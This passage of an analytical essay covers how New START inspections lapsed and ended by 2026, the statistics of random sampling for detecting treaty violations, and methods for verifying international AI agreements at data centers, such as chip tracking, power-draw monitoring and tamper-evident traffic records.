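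American officials, for their part, complained about new Russian weapons that the treaty did not cover, such as the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile and Poseidon torpedo. The two sides could add new types to the treaty by agreement, but by early 2019 neither had formally proposed doing so. Inspectors had no right to look at weapons outside the treaty, so more inspections would not have addressed this complaint.

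### From the pandemic pause to Russia's refusal

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the coronavirus. They kept exchanging data and notifications, including nearly 860 notifications between September 2020 and March 2021. In February 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, to February 5, 2026. The Federation of American Scientists judged that spring that notifications and satellites had provided adequate verification without inspectors, though it hoped inspections would soon resume.

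Talks on resuming inspections began in mid-2021 and did not succeed. AP's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* (2023) reports that the commission last met that October. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but the two countries still exchanged their usual figures the next month. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* lists 1,515 deployed warheads for the United States and 1,474 for Russia, both under the limit of 1,550.

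In the summer of 2022 the United States notified Russia that it intended to conduct an inspection. Russia refused, and on August 8 it announced that it was temporarily withdrawing all its sites from inspection.

Russia's main argument was that its own inspectors could no longer reach the United States. TASS, the Russian state news agency, lists three obstacles that followed from Western sanctions: a ban on the passage of Russian aircraft carrying inspectors, visa problems in transit, and difficulty paying for services. According to the Arms Control Association, the Russian foreign ministry said the American attempt to resume inspections created "unilateral advantages for the United States". Russia also continued to cite coronavirus rules as an obstacle.

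The ministry also complained that the United States had tried to inspect without prior notice. This is odd, because New START inspections were meant to come at short notice, and the United States had given that notice. Russia probably meant that the notice came before the two sides had agreed on how to resume inspections. In the same statement, quoted by The Moscow Times (2022), the ministry urged both sides to stop trying to "artificially speed up" the process and to study the problems first.

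Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, replied on August 16 that American sanctions did not prevent Russian inspectors from working in the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. In January 2023 the Department said there was "nothing preventing" them from traveling there, The Washington Times (2023) reports.

Price addressed only American measures, but Russia's complaint about transit also involved the countries between Russia and the United States. The US government kept the details of the talks confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it offered a workable route. Russia may well have had real difficulties with travel.

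Russia's legal argument was weaker. It relied on the treaty's clause for rare, temporary exemptions and applied it to every site at once. The State Department objected that Russia had not cited specific conditions at any specific site. The obstacles Russia cited all concerned getting its own inspectors to American bases, and none of them made a Russian base unable to host inspectors.

The commission, where the two sides could have worked out the problems with flights and visas, was due to meet in Cairo on November 29, 2022, mainly to discuss inspections, but Russia called it off a day before. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, gave technical and political reasons, including the war in Ukraine. He first described the meeting as postponed and later said, "It's just been canceled." According to the Arms Control Association, he also said that the decision "was made at the political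 level". In December the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the meeting was canceled at least partly because it was impossible to discuss strategic stability while ignoring events in Ukraine.

These remarks suggest that practical obstacles were not the main reason for keeping inspectors out. If Russia had mostly wanted its inspectors to travel, it would have had good reason to attend. The State Department concluded that Russia's real grievance was the sanctions that the United States and other countries had imposed.

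### Noncompliance, suspension and countermeasures

On January 31, 2023, the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating New START, its first such charge since the treaty took effect. The department cited Russia's refusal to allow inspections and its failure to reschedule the commission meeting within the treaty's 45-day limit. A senior official said Russia could easily remedy both.

In its last data exchange, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The Department separately said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within that limit throughout 2022. It thought Russia was probably below the limit at the end of the year, and that any excess in earlier months was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

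Three weeks later, on February 21, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend the treaty, and he signed the law on February 28. TASS presents the suspension as a response to American demands for inspections when Russia could not carry out its own. Putin also cited hostile Western actions. The foreign ministry accused the United States of "seriously violating" the treaty's numerical limits, probably a stronger form of the old complaint about converted launchers. The United States called the accusation baseless.

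Russia said it would keep to the limits and might reverse the suspension if Washington worked to reduce tensions. But on the day the law was signed, it stopped sending the data and notifications the treaty required. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid and Russia still bound by the treaty. In March it proposed an emergency meeting of the commission, but Russia refused.

The United States responded by withholding the same things from Russia. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), it withheld its data update for March 1, 2023, and stopped sending treaty notifications on June 1. It also withheld telemetry from missile tests and suspended Russia's inspections of American sites. The Department described these steps as lawful countermeasures, meaning acts that would normally break a treaty but that international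 law permits in response to the other side's breach.

These measures put both countries on equal terms but did not persuade Russia to return. They also hurt Russia less than they would have in 2019, since it had already given up inspections and most of the information exchange. TASS reports that in June 2023 the two governments agreed to keep notifying each other of missile launches and major exercises, and confirmed that they intended to stay within the limits. Such notices reduce the risk that one side will mistake a test for an attack, so both had reason to continue them even during the war.

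Washington also softened its position on talks. The Arms Control Association reports that in September 2022 the White House said inspections had to resume before any formal talks on a successor treaty. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, offered to discuss a successor "without preconditions". Russia reportedly declined that December.

### What each side could still know

The two countries lost their sources of information about each other in stages.

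| Source of information | When it stopped |
|---|---|
| Inspections | March 2020 |
| Meetings of the commission | After October 2021 |
| Twice-yearly data on forces | After September 2022 |
| Notifications of movements and changes | Russia on February 28, 2023; the United States on June 1, 2023 |
| Satellites and other national technical means | Still in use |

The early stages did less damage because the data exchange continued. In 2021 and 2022 American analysts still received a warhead total for each Russian missile base. They could no longer check it on site, but they could compare it with satellite images and notifications. From 2023 they no longer had a current declaration to check.

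Steven Pifer, an arms control expert at Stanford University, had warned in a report by Kelemen (2023) for the American broadcaster NPR that the longer the gap in inspections lasted, the more it would "raise questions about the ability to deter cheating".

The State Department's report for 2024 is the best public evidence of what the United States could still establish without inspectors. The department expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times.

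Small changes are hard to detect, partly because the deployed total changes whenever a missile goes into storage or a submarine enters long-term maintenance. Without notifications of these changes, a declared total to start from, or inspectors at the bases, American analysts could only estimate the number. If Russia was still near the 1,549 warheads it had declared in 2022, deploying one more missile with several warheads could put it over the limit.

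The Department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number, but called them "uniquely valuable" for judging compliance. It also concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security. The Department's detailed findings are in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot test the claim of high confidence or see how much of that confidence rests on sources other than satellites.

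Russia lost the same kinds of information about American forces. It could still learn something from the American government's public reports to Congress on changes to its own arsenal. The report for 2024 states that the United States eliminated six Minuteman III missiles and the first stages of eight Trident II missiles that year. It doesn't give the number of deployed American warheads, which mattered most, so Russia also had to rely on its own intelligence for that figure.

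### Expiry and the position in December 2026

The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for a year after expiry if the United States did the same. He did not offer to restore inspections, so each side would still have had to judge the other's compliance from a distance. President Donald Trump called the proposal a "good idea", but Washington never answered officially, according to TASS.

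New START expired on February 5, 2026, ending the legal limits on warheads and launchers, the right to inspect, and the ban on interfering with the other side's satellites. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that an extension would not have helped the United States even if it had been legally possible. He objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. Russia wants any new agreement to take account of British and French weapons.

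Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, told Fox News that each side could add several hundred warheads to the missiles and bombers it already had, though this would take time. Satellites are least useful for detecting this kind of increase.

Hopes of a new agreement rose briefly in November 2026, when Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, held their first three-way meeting, in Shenzhen. Trump said the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that Chinese state media and the Kremlin called the result a "peace declaration".

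The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated the 1985 Reagan-Gorbachev statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration contains no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters also found no timetable for the talks and no mention of a three-way agreement to reduce weapons, as relayed in Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

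China's position makes a quick agreement unlikely. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda*. China has long refused to negotiate limits until the other two make deep cuts. Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat that condition, which could be a small sign of movement or just a host's politeness. On the morning of the summit, Trump said that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons first, which he called "a hard thing".

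As of December 2026, neither the United States nor Russia has the right to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces. A new agreement could reuse New START's inspection rules, but the two governments would first have to exchange new declarations, because the data they last exchanged are from September 2022.

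## What a limited number of inspections can detect

New START let American inspectors count the warheads on at most ten Russian missiles a year. Senator Kit Bond, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained in November 2010 that this was only 2 to 3 percent of the Russian force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START* answered that the percentage was irrelevant, because the chance of detecting cheating depends on how many missiles inspectors check and hardly at all on how many exist. The Federation was right about the statistics, but the result depends on several conditions, some of which are hard to meet.

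### The chance of finding at least one violation

Suppose Russia secretly puts more warheads than it has declared on a fraction f of its missiles, and inspectors pick one missile at random. The chance that they pick a correctly declared one is 1 − f. If they make n independent picks, the chance that every one is correct is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one overloaded missile is therefore:

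1 − (1 − f)^n

The size of the force does not appear in the formula. If Russia overloads 10% of its missiles, it has a 90% chance of passing one check, an 81% chance of passing two and a 35% chance of passing ten. Ten checks therefore have a 65% chance of detecting the overloading.

| Share of missiles overloaded | Chance of detection in one year (10 checks) | In three years (30 checks) |
|---|---|---|
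| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% |

Ten checks a year is an upper bound, because visits to bomber bases counted toward the same quota of ten Type One inspections. If three of the ten were at bomber bases, the yearly chance of catching a 10% violation would fall from 65% to 52%.

The formula assumes that inspectors can pick the same missile twice. That suits visits spread over a year, since a missile that passed in March could be carrying extra warheads by October. But a team that checks many items in one visit will not check any of them twice. In that case, if r of N items are in violation, the chance that n checks miss all of them is exactly C(N − r, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

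The difference between the exact and simple formulas matters at small sites. Suppose a site declares 20 servers and one is missing. Checking ten different servers has a 50% chance of finding the gap, but the simple formula gives 40%. Checking all 20 is certain to find it, but the simple formula gives only 64%. With ten checks on 100 missiles, ten of them overloaded, the exact formula gives 67% and the simple one 65%. A sensible rule is to use the exact formula once the checks cover more than about a tenth of the items. Baker uses the simple formula for AI chips and notes that it is slightly conservative. The IAEA chooses sample sizes with its own approximation, which *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found differs from the exact answer by at most three items.

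### Checking chips by serial number

Suppose a data center declares 100,000 AI chips, but its owner has secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. Inspectors draw 300 serial numbers at random from the declared list and ask to see those chips. The chance that at least one of the 300 is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

The same 300 checks would be enough at a site with a million chips, but the missing 1% there would be 10,000 chips instead of 1,000. To detect a fixed number of missing chips, inspectors have to check more as the stock grows. A 95% chance of detection takes roughly 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of chips missing, so detecting 1,000 missing chips in a million takes about 3,000 checks.

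Shavit (2023) did this calculation for forbidden training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* He assumes that each chip keeps occasional records of the model it is training, so a single chip from the run can expose it. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 arithmetic operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about seven chips a year at an owner with 1,000 chips, 771 at an owner with 100,000, and 77,200 at an owner with 10 million. Bigger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. For a run about 13 times as large, 60 checks a year would be enough at the owner with 100,000 chips.

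A government could also make several companies each contribute a few chips to one forbidden run, so that each company's share is tiny. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock and sampling from it. Assuming 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an Nvidia H100, he estimates that this would take about 232,000 checks a year. He thinks about 232 inspectors could do this, based on his guess that each could check 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

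Baker also considered a much larger stock of 2.5 billion chips. Detecting a violation that used 100,000 of them would take 58,000 checks a year, and detecting one that used 10,000 would take 580,000. He roughly estimates that the IAEA already examines 140,000 items a year.

Random checks work badly when one or two items are enough for a serious violation. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives an invented but realistic example of a uranium enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders, where inspectors make 137 measurements. Their chance of detecting a well-planned theft of enough uranium for a bomb is only 11.2%. The thief does best by taking nearly all of it from a single cylinder of enriched uranium and the rest from the plant's depleted uranium. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8%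 chance of choosing that cylinder. Sampling suits AI training better, as long as the forbidden runs need thousands of chips.

### What the formula takes for granted

The host must not be able to predict which missile inspectors will choose. Under New START, inspectors chose a base first and then a missile there, which differs from choosing at random from the whole force. Suppose Russia has 400 missiles at ten bases, including 100 at one large base. If inspectors are equally likely to choose each base, Russia can put all 40 of its overloaded missiles at the large one. Each visit then has a 4% chance of finding an overloaded missile (10% times 40%) instead of 10%, and the yearly chance of detection falls from 65% to 34%. Inspectors can prevent this by making the chance of choosing each base proportional to the number of missiles there.

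Items must also stay where they are once the host knows which site the inspectors will visit. Without New START's movement freeze, Russian crews could have removed the extra warheads before the team reached the base, and the chance of detection would have dropped toward zero no matter how many visits there were. At a data center, chips brought in matter as well as chips taken out, because an owner with missing chips could borrow some from another site. Inspectors could catch this by asking for particular serial numbers instead of only counting chips, but the owner could still try to bring the missing chips back in time. Baker suggests posting inspectors at the exits of rooms and buildings to stop the owner from moving chips around during a visit.

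Russia could also have put the extra warheads on missiles that were away on patrol, out of the inspectors' reach. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in its 2010 report on the treaty, thought this would be impractical to sustain. Equipment has to come back for maintenance, and all crews need training away from base, including those without extra warheads. The inspectors also recorded serial numbers at each visit, so they would notice if the same launchers were always away.

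Inspectors must also recognize a violation when they see one. If they spot an overloaded missile with probability q, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fq)^n. At q = 50%, the yearly chance of catching a 10% violation drops from 65% to 40%, the same as if Russia had overloaded half as many missiles. This was a concern after the trouble with Russian warhead covers under START I. Bond pointed out that satellites could still verify START I's fixed count per missile, but New START's count depended on inspections.

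IAEA rules treat a container as suspect only if the inspectors' reading is off by more than three standard deviations. A state can therefore take a little material from many containers, in which case inspectors will probably select one of them but may not recognize the loss. Or it can take a lot from a few, in which case inspectors probably won't select one but would recognize the loss if they did. Bevill and colleagues explain that the agency assumes the state will choose whichever mix gives it the best chance of avoiding detection. With chips, a serial number check will show that a chip is missing, but not what the remaining chips have been computing.

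The sample covers only what the state has declared, which is its most serious limitation. If Russia had kept missiles at a secret base, or if a company ran 10,000 chips in an unlisted building, f would be zero at every declared site and no number of checks there would detect the violation. This is why Shavit wants governments to track chips from the few factories that make them, although he concedes the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023 may be impossible to locate.

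Secret nuclear sites have mostly been found through intelligence. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using special powers that the Security Council granted after the Gulf War. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding hidden data centers as a separate problem from checking declared ones. It suggests whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence, but acknowledges that nobody knows how well these would work. After a tip, a state still needs a challenge right, or something like it, to get inside the site.

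### Deterrence as a bet

Inspections can also deter cheating by making its expected loss larger than its expected gain. Let B be what a state gains if its cheating stays secret, L what it loses if inspectors find out, and p the chance that they do. Cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − p)B is greater than pL. At p = 65%, a loss a little over half the gain is enough to deter cheating. At p = 40% the loss has to be 1.5 times the gain, and at p = 10% nine times. This assumes that a state keeps none of the gain once inspectors find out, which overstates the deterrent effect if the cheating has gone on for years.

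Edward Warner, the Defense Secretary's representative at the New START talks, made the same argument to senators in July 2010. He testified that each side would know the other had "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

The size of L depends on what other governments do. The Senate committee recalled that when the Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons, the United States could do little except publicize the evidence and prepare for a possible attack. It thought the United States was in a better position under New START because it was keeping spare warheads that it could load onto its missiles and bombers, which would cancel much of Russia's gain from cheating. Russia also had little reason to risk cheating because it could strengthen its forces legally, such as by building more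 bombers.

This reasoning applies to secret cheating, and not to an open refusal to admit inspectors like Russia's in 2022.

### Any violation, or one that matters

If one missile out of 400 carries an extra warhead, ten random checks have a 2.5% chance of finding it. No inspection quota that Russia or the United States would accept could reliably catch so small a violation, and American officials did not claim that one could. Since the Reagan administration, they had asked for "effective verification". Ambassador Paul Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that this meant detecting any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates applied nearly the same test to New START.

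The standard covers both the size of a violation and the time it takes to detect. If Russia overloads a fraction f of its missiles, inspectors need 1/f checks on average to find the first violation. At ten checks a year, that takes one year if 10% of the missiles are overloaded and two years if 5% are. The Federation of American Scientists chose 10% for its example because the number of American warheads ready to launch changes by about that much whenever a missile submarine goes on or off patrol.

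Gates told the committee that Russia would not be able to cheat on a militarily significant scale. American submarines at sea would survive an attack and could retaliate, however many warheads Russia had. Bond quoted a State Department assessment that "even large-scale cheating" would not affect the submarines and bombers, and asked what the treaty was worth if no amount of cheating mattered. His question was a good one, because if officials set the threshold for significance that high, a treaty with no inspections would pass the test too. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, made a better argument for inspections. He told the committee that without the treaty the United States would have to guess at Russia's forces, and could end up building too many weapons or too few.

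Bond was also right that one overloaded missile would not prove that Russia had more than 1,550 warheads in total, and the committee largely conceded this. If some missiles of a type carry three warheads and others six, one missile with the wrong number might result from a clerical error, but several would be hard to excuse.

Clean results also build confidence, but slowly. After ten checks without a discrepancy, inspectors can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of missiles are overloaded. That limit falls to about 10% after 30 clean checks and about 3% after 90, the most that could have been done in nine full years of inspections. The committee expected clean results to justify confidence within "only a few years", which is reasonable for large violations but too optimistic for small ones.

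The Heritage Foundation's *Senate Must Scrutinize Deeply Flawed New START Verification Measures* warned that Russia might far exceed the limit within ten years, with some of the warheads going undetected. Some warheads could go undetected, but random checks are best at detecting a large excess. If Russia overloaded just 5% of its missiles for the whole ten years, 100 random checks would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile.

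In the Senate debate printed in the Congressional Record (2010), opponents quoted John Bolton and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, who both held that verification matters more as arsenals shrink. The stakes do rise, because the same number of hidden warheads makes more difference to a small arsenal, but violations also become easier to find by sampling. Forty overloaded missiles are 5% of a force of 800 and 10% of a force of 400, so the yearly chance of finding one rises from 40% to 65%.

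In Bond's more troubling scenario, Russia would legally store spare warheads near its missiles and commit no violation until it loaded them quickly in a crisis. Inspectors making ten visits a year, or about one every five weeks, might well miss the loading. The Federation of American Scientists replied that satellites would detect such a rush. That is plausible for hurried work at many silos, but less so for a slow increase during routine maintenance, which inspectors would have more time to find.

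An agreement on AI would need its own definition of a significant violation, and inspectors would have less time to detect one. A large training run can finish within months, and discovering it a year later would not undo the harm if copies of the model had already spread. Shavit proposes setting the inspectors' threshold at a fraction of the forbidden amount of computation and checking chips on a rolling basis, which would give inspectors a chance of finding the run before it is complete. This would require more checks, because a smaller run leaves evidence on fewer chips.

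## What inspectors could establish at a data center

Random checks of the kind Shavit proposes depend on inspectors being able to tell whether a chip has been used to break a rule. Inspectors at a data center might want to know whether a state has an undeclared site, whether its declared chips are where it says they are, and what those chips have been computing. Existing tools can count chips and confirm that a suspect building is a data center. They show very little about what the chips have computed, because an operator can destroy that evidence before inspectors arrive.

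### How long the evidence lasts

The notice periods in earlier treaties worked when the evidence lasted longer than the notice. No government can build or scrap a missile in a day, and chemical residues can last for years. Extra warheads are easier to remove, which is why New START needed its early freeze on movement.

A data center's transformers and cooling plant would also take a long time to remove. Chips are easier to move, but a cluster of 200,000 fills 25,000 servers with eight chips each. Workers carrying out 100 servers an hour, day and night, would need more than ten days to empty it. At that rate they could clear a site with 10,000 chips in under 13 hours, so a day's notice would be too long there unless cameras or inspectors were already monitoring the exits.

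A workload, which is what the chips are computing at the time, can disappear much faster. An operator can stop a training run in seconds, and the chips' working memory is erased when the power goes off. Deleting the saved files takes longer, but far less than a day. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions, so inspectors have no equivalent of a soil sample to take. The finished model may survive as a file, but the operator can keep it in another country.

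Some evidence is outside the operator's control, including the electricity company's records and employees' memories of what they worked on. The electricity records show how heavily the site's computers were used, but not what they were computing. The whistleblower programs and staff interviews that Baker and colleagues suggest need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

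A treaty could require the operator to preserve all its files from the moment of notice, much like a movement freeze on missiles. Inspectors can check that freeze against a declared list of missiles, but they would have no list of the files that existed an hour earlier. To learn about past computing, they need a record that equipment made as the computing happened and that the operator could not change.

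### Is there an undeclared data center?

The size of a data center largely determines whether anyone outside can spot it. If each chip draws about 1.5 kW, including cooling, a cluster of 200,000 chips draws about 300 MW. It needs a high-voltage connection and rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Sixteen chips would draw about 24 kW, roughly half as much as a 50 kW electric car charger, and fit in two servers in an ordinary office.

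Clusters of 16 chips matter because at least one proposal for controlling AI would cover them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. It lists 16 H100 chips as the level at which monitoring would start under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues.

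Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate how visible sites of different sizes are, assuming about 1 kW per H100-equivalent (the computing power of one H100).

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
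| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin. It comes mainly from one image classifier, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

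Inspectors can use electricity records to list sites to check, but the records do not identify AI chips. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and so do aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines.

Counting chips sets a rough upper limit on how many could be hidden. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is still enough for several very large clusters, though the chips are unlikely to all be in one place.

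For this reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, like Shavit, recommend that governments track chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart add that several modest sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, might together train one large model.

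A single cluster of 16 chips is a much smaller danger. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak, the cluster needs about five years to reach 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run. But the draft allows only 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model, and 16 chips could do that in six months. Satellites and surprise visits could not enforce this lower limit, so enforcement would depend on chip tracking and informants.

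Once a tip has given inspectors an address, they can learn a lot from a visit of a few hours. They can open a server and see what kind of chip is in it. If the host has already removed the servers, they can still check whether the power supply, cooling pipes and fiber-optic cabling fit what the owner says the building is for. An empty hall with 100 MW of cooling would be strong evidence of a data center, but it would not prove that AI chips had been there, since other computers need cooling too.

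### Are the declared chips there?

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors could check declared chips. The paper is aimed at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. The company would first hand over its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will escort the inspectors. At the site, inspectors would find a random sample of the listed chips, check their serial numbers and photograph them. They would then report any discrepancy and the company's explanation.

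The inventory and the map would have to be on file before a surprise visit, like the missile database under New START. Otherwise the operator could write the inventory to match whatever was in the building that day.

A cruder check is whether the building could hold and run the chips in its inventory. At 1.5 kW per chip, a site with 100 MW of power and cooling cannot run 200,000 chips at once. Avellar and Grunewald note that even inspectors without serial numbers can learn something when a building is plainly too small for the chips it should hold.

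Serial-number stickers are easy to copy. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas bearing copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check escorts' credentials, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works.

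A stronger test is to have a running chip prove its identity with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. A replica would not have the key. Scher and Thiergart warn that it is not publicly known how well existing chips would protect their keys from a state with physical access. A state that extracted a key could make another chip pass for the original.

Between visits, seals and cameras can show whether anyone has moved the chips. The IAEA already uses cameras in housings that reveal tampering. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who interferes with one appears on the other's recording. Live video could replace some visits. But an operator might send AI-generated footage, so inspectors would have to make unexpected requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack.

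Inspectors could also have chips brought to them. BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Operators already remove chips to replace broken ones. One American supercomputing center replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 AI chips a year. The method protects secrets fairly well, since inspectors don't enter the building and a chip's working memory is blank after removal. But it shows only that a chip was probably in the country, not that it was at the declared site.

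A chip can also help show where it is. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply means the chip must be close to the server. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing such a system. It works only when chips are switched on and connected, and its security depends on the same secret keys.

### What are the chips doing?

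An inspector can't tell by looking at servers whether the chips are training a model or answering users. The operator can show logs, but it may have edited them. Unless somebody installed monitoring equipment beforehand, a visit could reveal a violation mainly if the operator was careless or an employee told the inspectors about it.

Governments could avoid part of the problem by limiting how chips are connected instead of what they compute. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that run a model for users mostly send and receive text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could trace the cables and seal the connectors without seeing any code. The slow connections would make it inefficient for many groups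 to train a model together, though a single group could still train a small one.

The draft treaty would require owners to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify, and inspectors or approved equipment would keep checking that they stayed off. Compliance would be easy to verify, but few owners would accept the shutdown for long.

### What power readings can show

The most developed evidence on monitoring comes from measurements of electrical power. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) distinguished training, answering users and non-AI work with 97% accuracy by measuring the current drawn by one chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reached about 98% using the chip's own readings of power, memory and activity. But detection fell as low as 43% for one kind of disguised training,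 and an operator who controls the chip might also falsify its readings.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, so that it flagged anything unlike them. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work on one chip, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

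At that rate, 200,000 chips would produce about 23,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of sensors together. The experiment used a tiny model and did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

The recordings are a weak point because they have to come from the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later miss training without any sign that it has failed. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chips during the recording, so visits would be useful for setting up the monitor as well as for catching cheating.

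A single meter on the whole building would be much easier to install than thousands of small sensors. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy computing and exchanging results, so a large run makes the building's power use rise and fall in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for following that rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows, or about three a day at one site.

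The most effective disguise found hid a training run in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with the false-alarm rate set at one in 1,000. In small experiments, an operator using the disguise also needed roughly two to nearly four times as much computing to train an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet tested the method on a real data center, and any other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

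Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing was done. The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers the chip is multiplying and their format. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, the power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.

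The limit fell to 5.9% when the verifier could also re-run the declared work and the other restrictions were the tightest considered. If that held at a site with 200,000 chips, it would leave room for the work of 11,800 chips. In a month, at the speed assumed above, those chips could do about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, 12 times the draft treaty's limit for a training run, so even a small percentage of a very large site's capacity can hide a serious violation.

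### Records the operator cannot change

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes equipment that would leave a lasting record of a data center's traffic. Network taps on every cable to the outside would compute hashes of the data passing through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but can't be used to work out what the data is. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would have to keep the data.

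Months later, the verifier could pick some hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The operator would put the data into a secure facility, which would check it against the hashes without showing it to the verifier. If the operator had deleted or changed any of it, the hashes would not match. By the sampling formula, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreported 0.1% of its records. Inspectors would no longer have to arrive before the operator deleted its files, because a missing file would count against the operator.

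The taps at the boundary are meant to stop the operator from secretly getting the results of forbidden training out of the building, but they do not prevent the training itself. They work only if inspectors can be sure that there is no other cable or radio link. So far, Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but no working device, though they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

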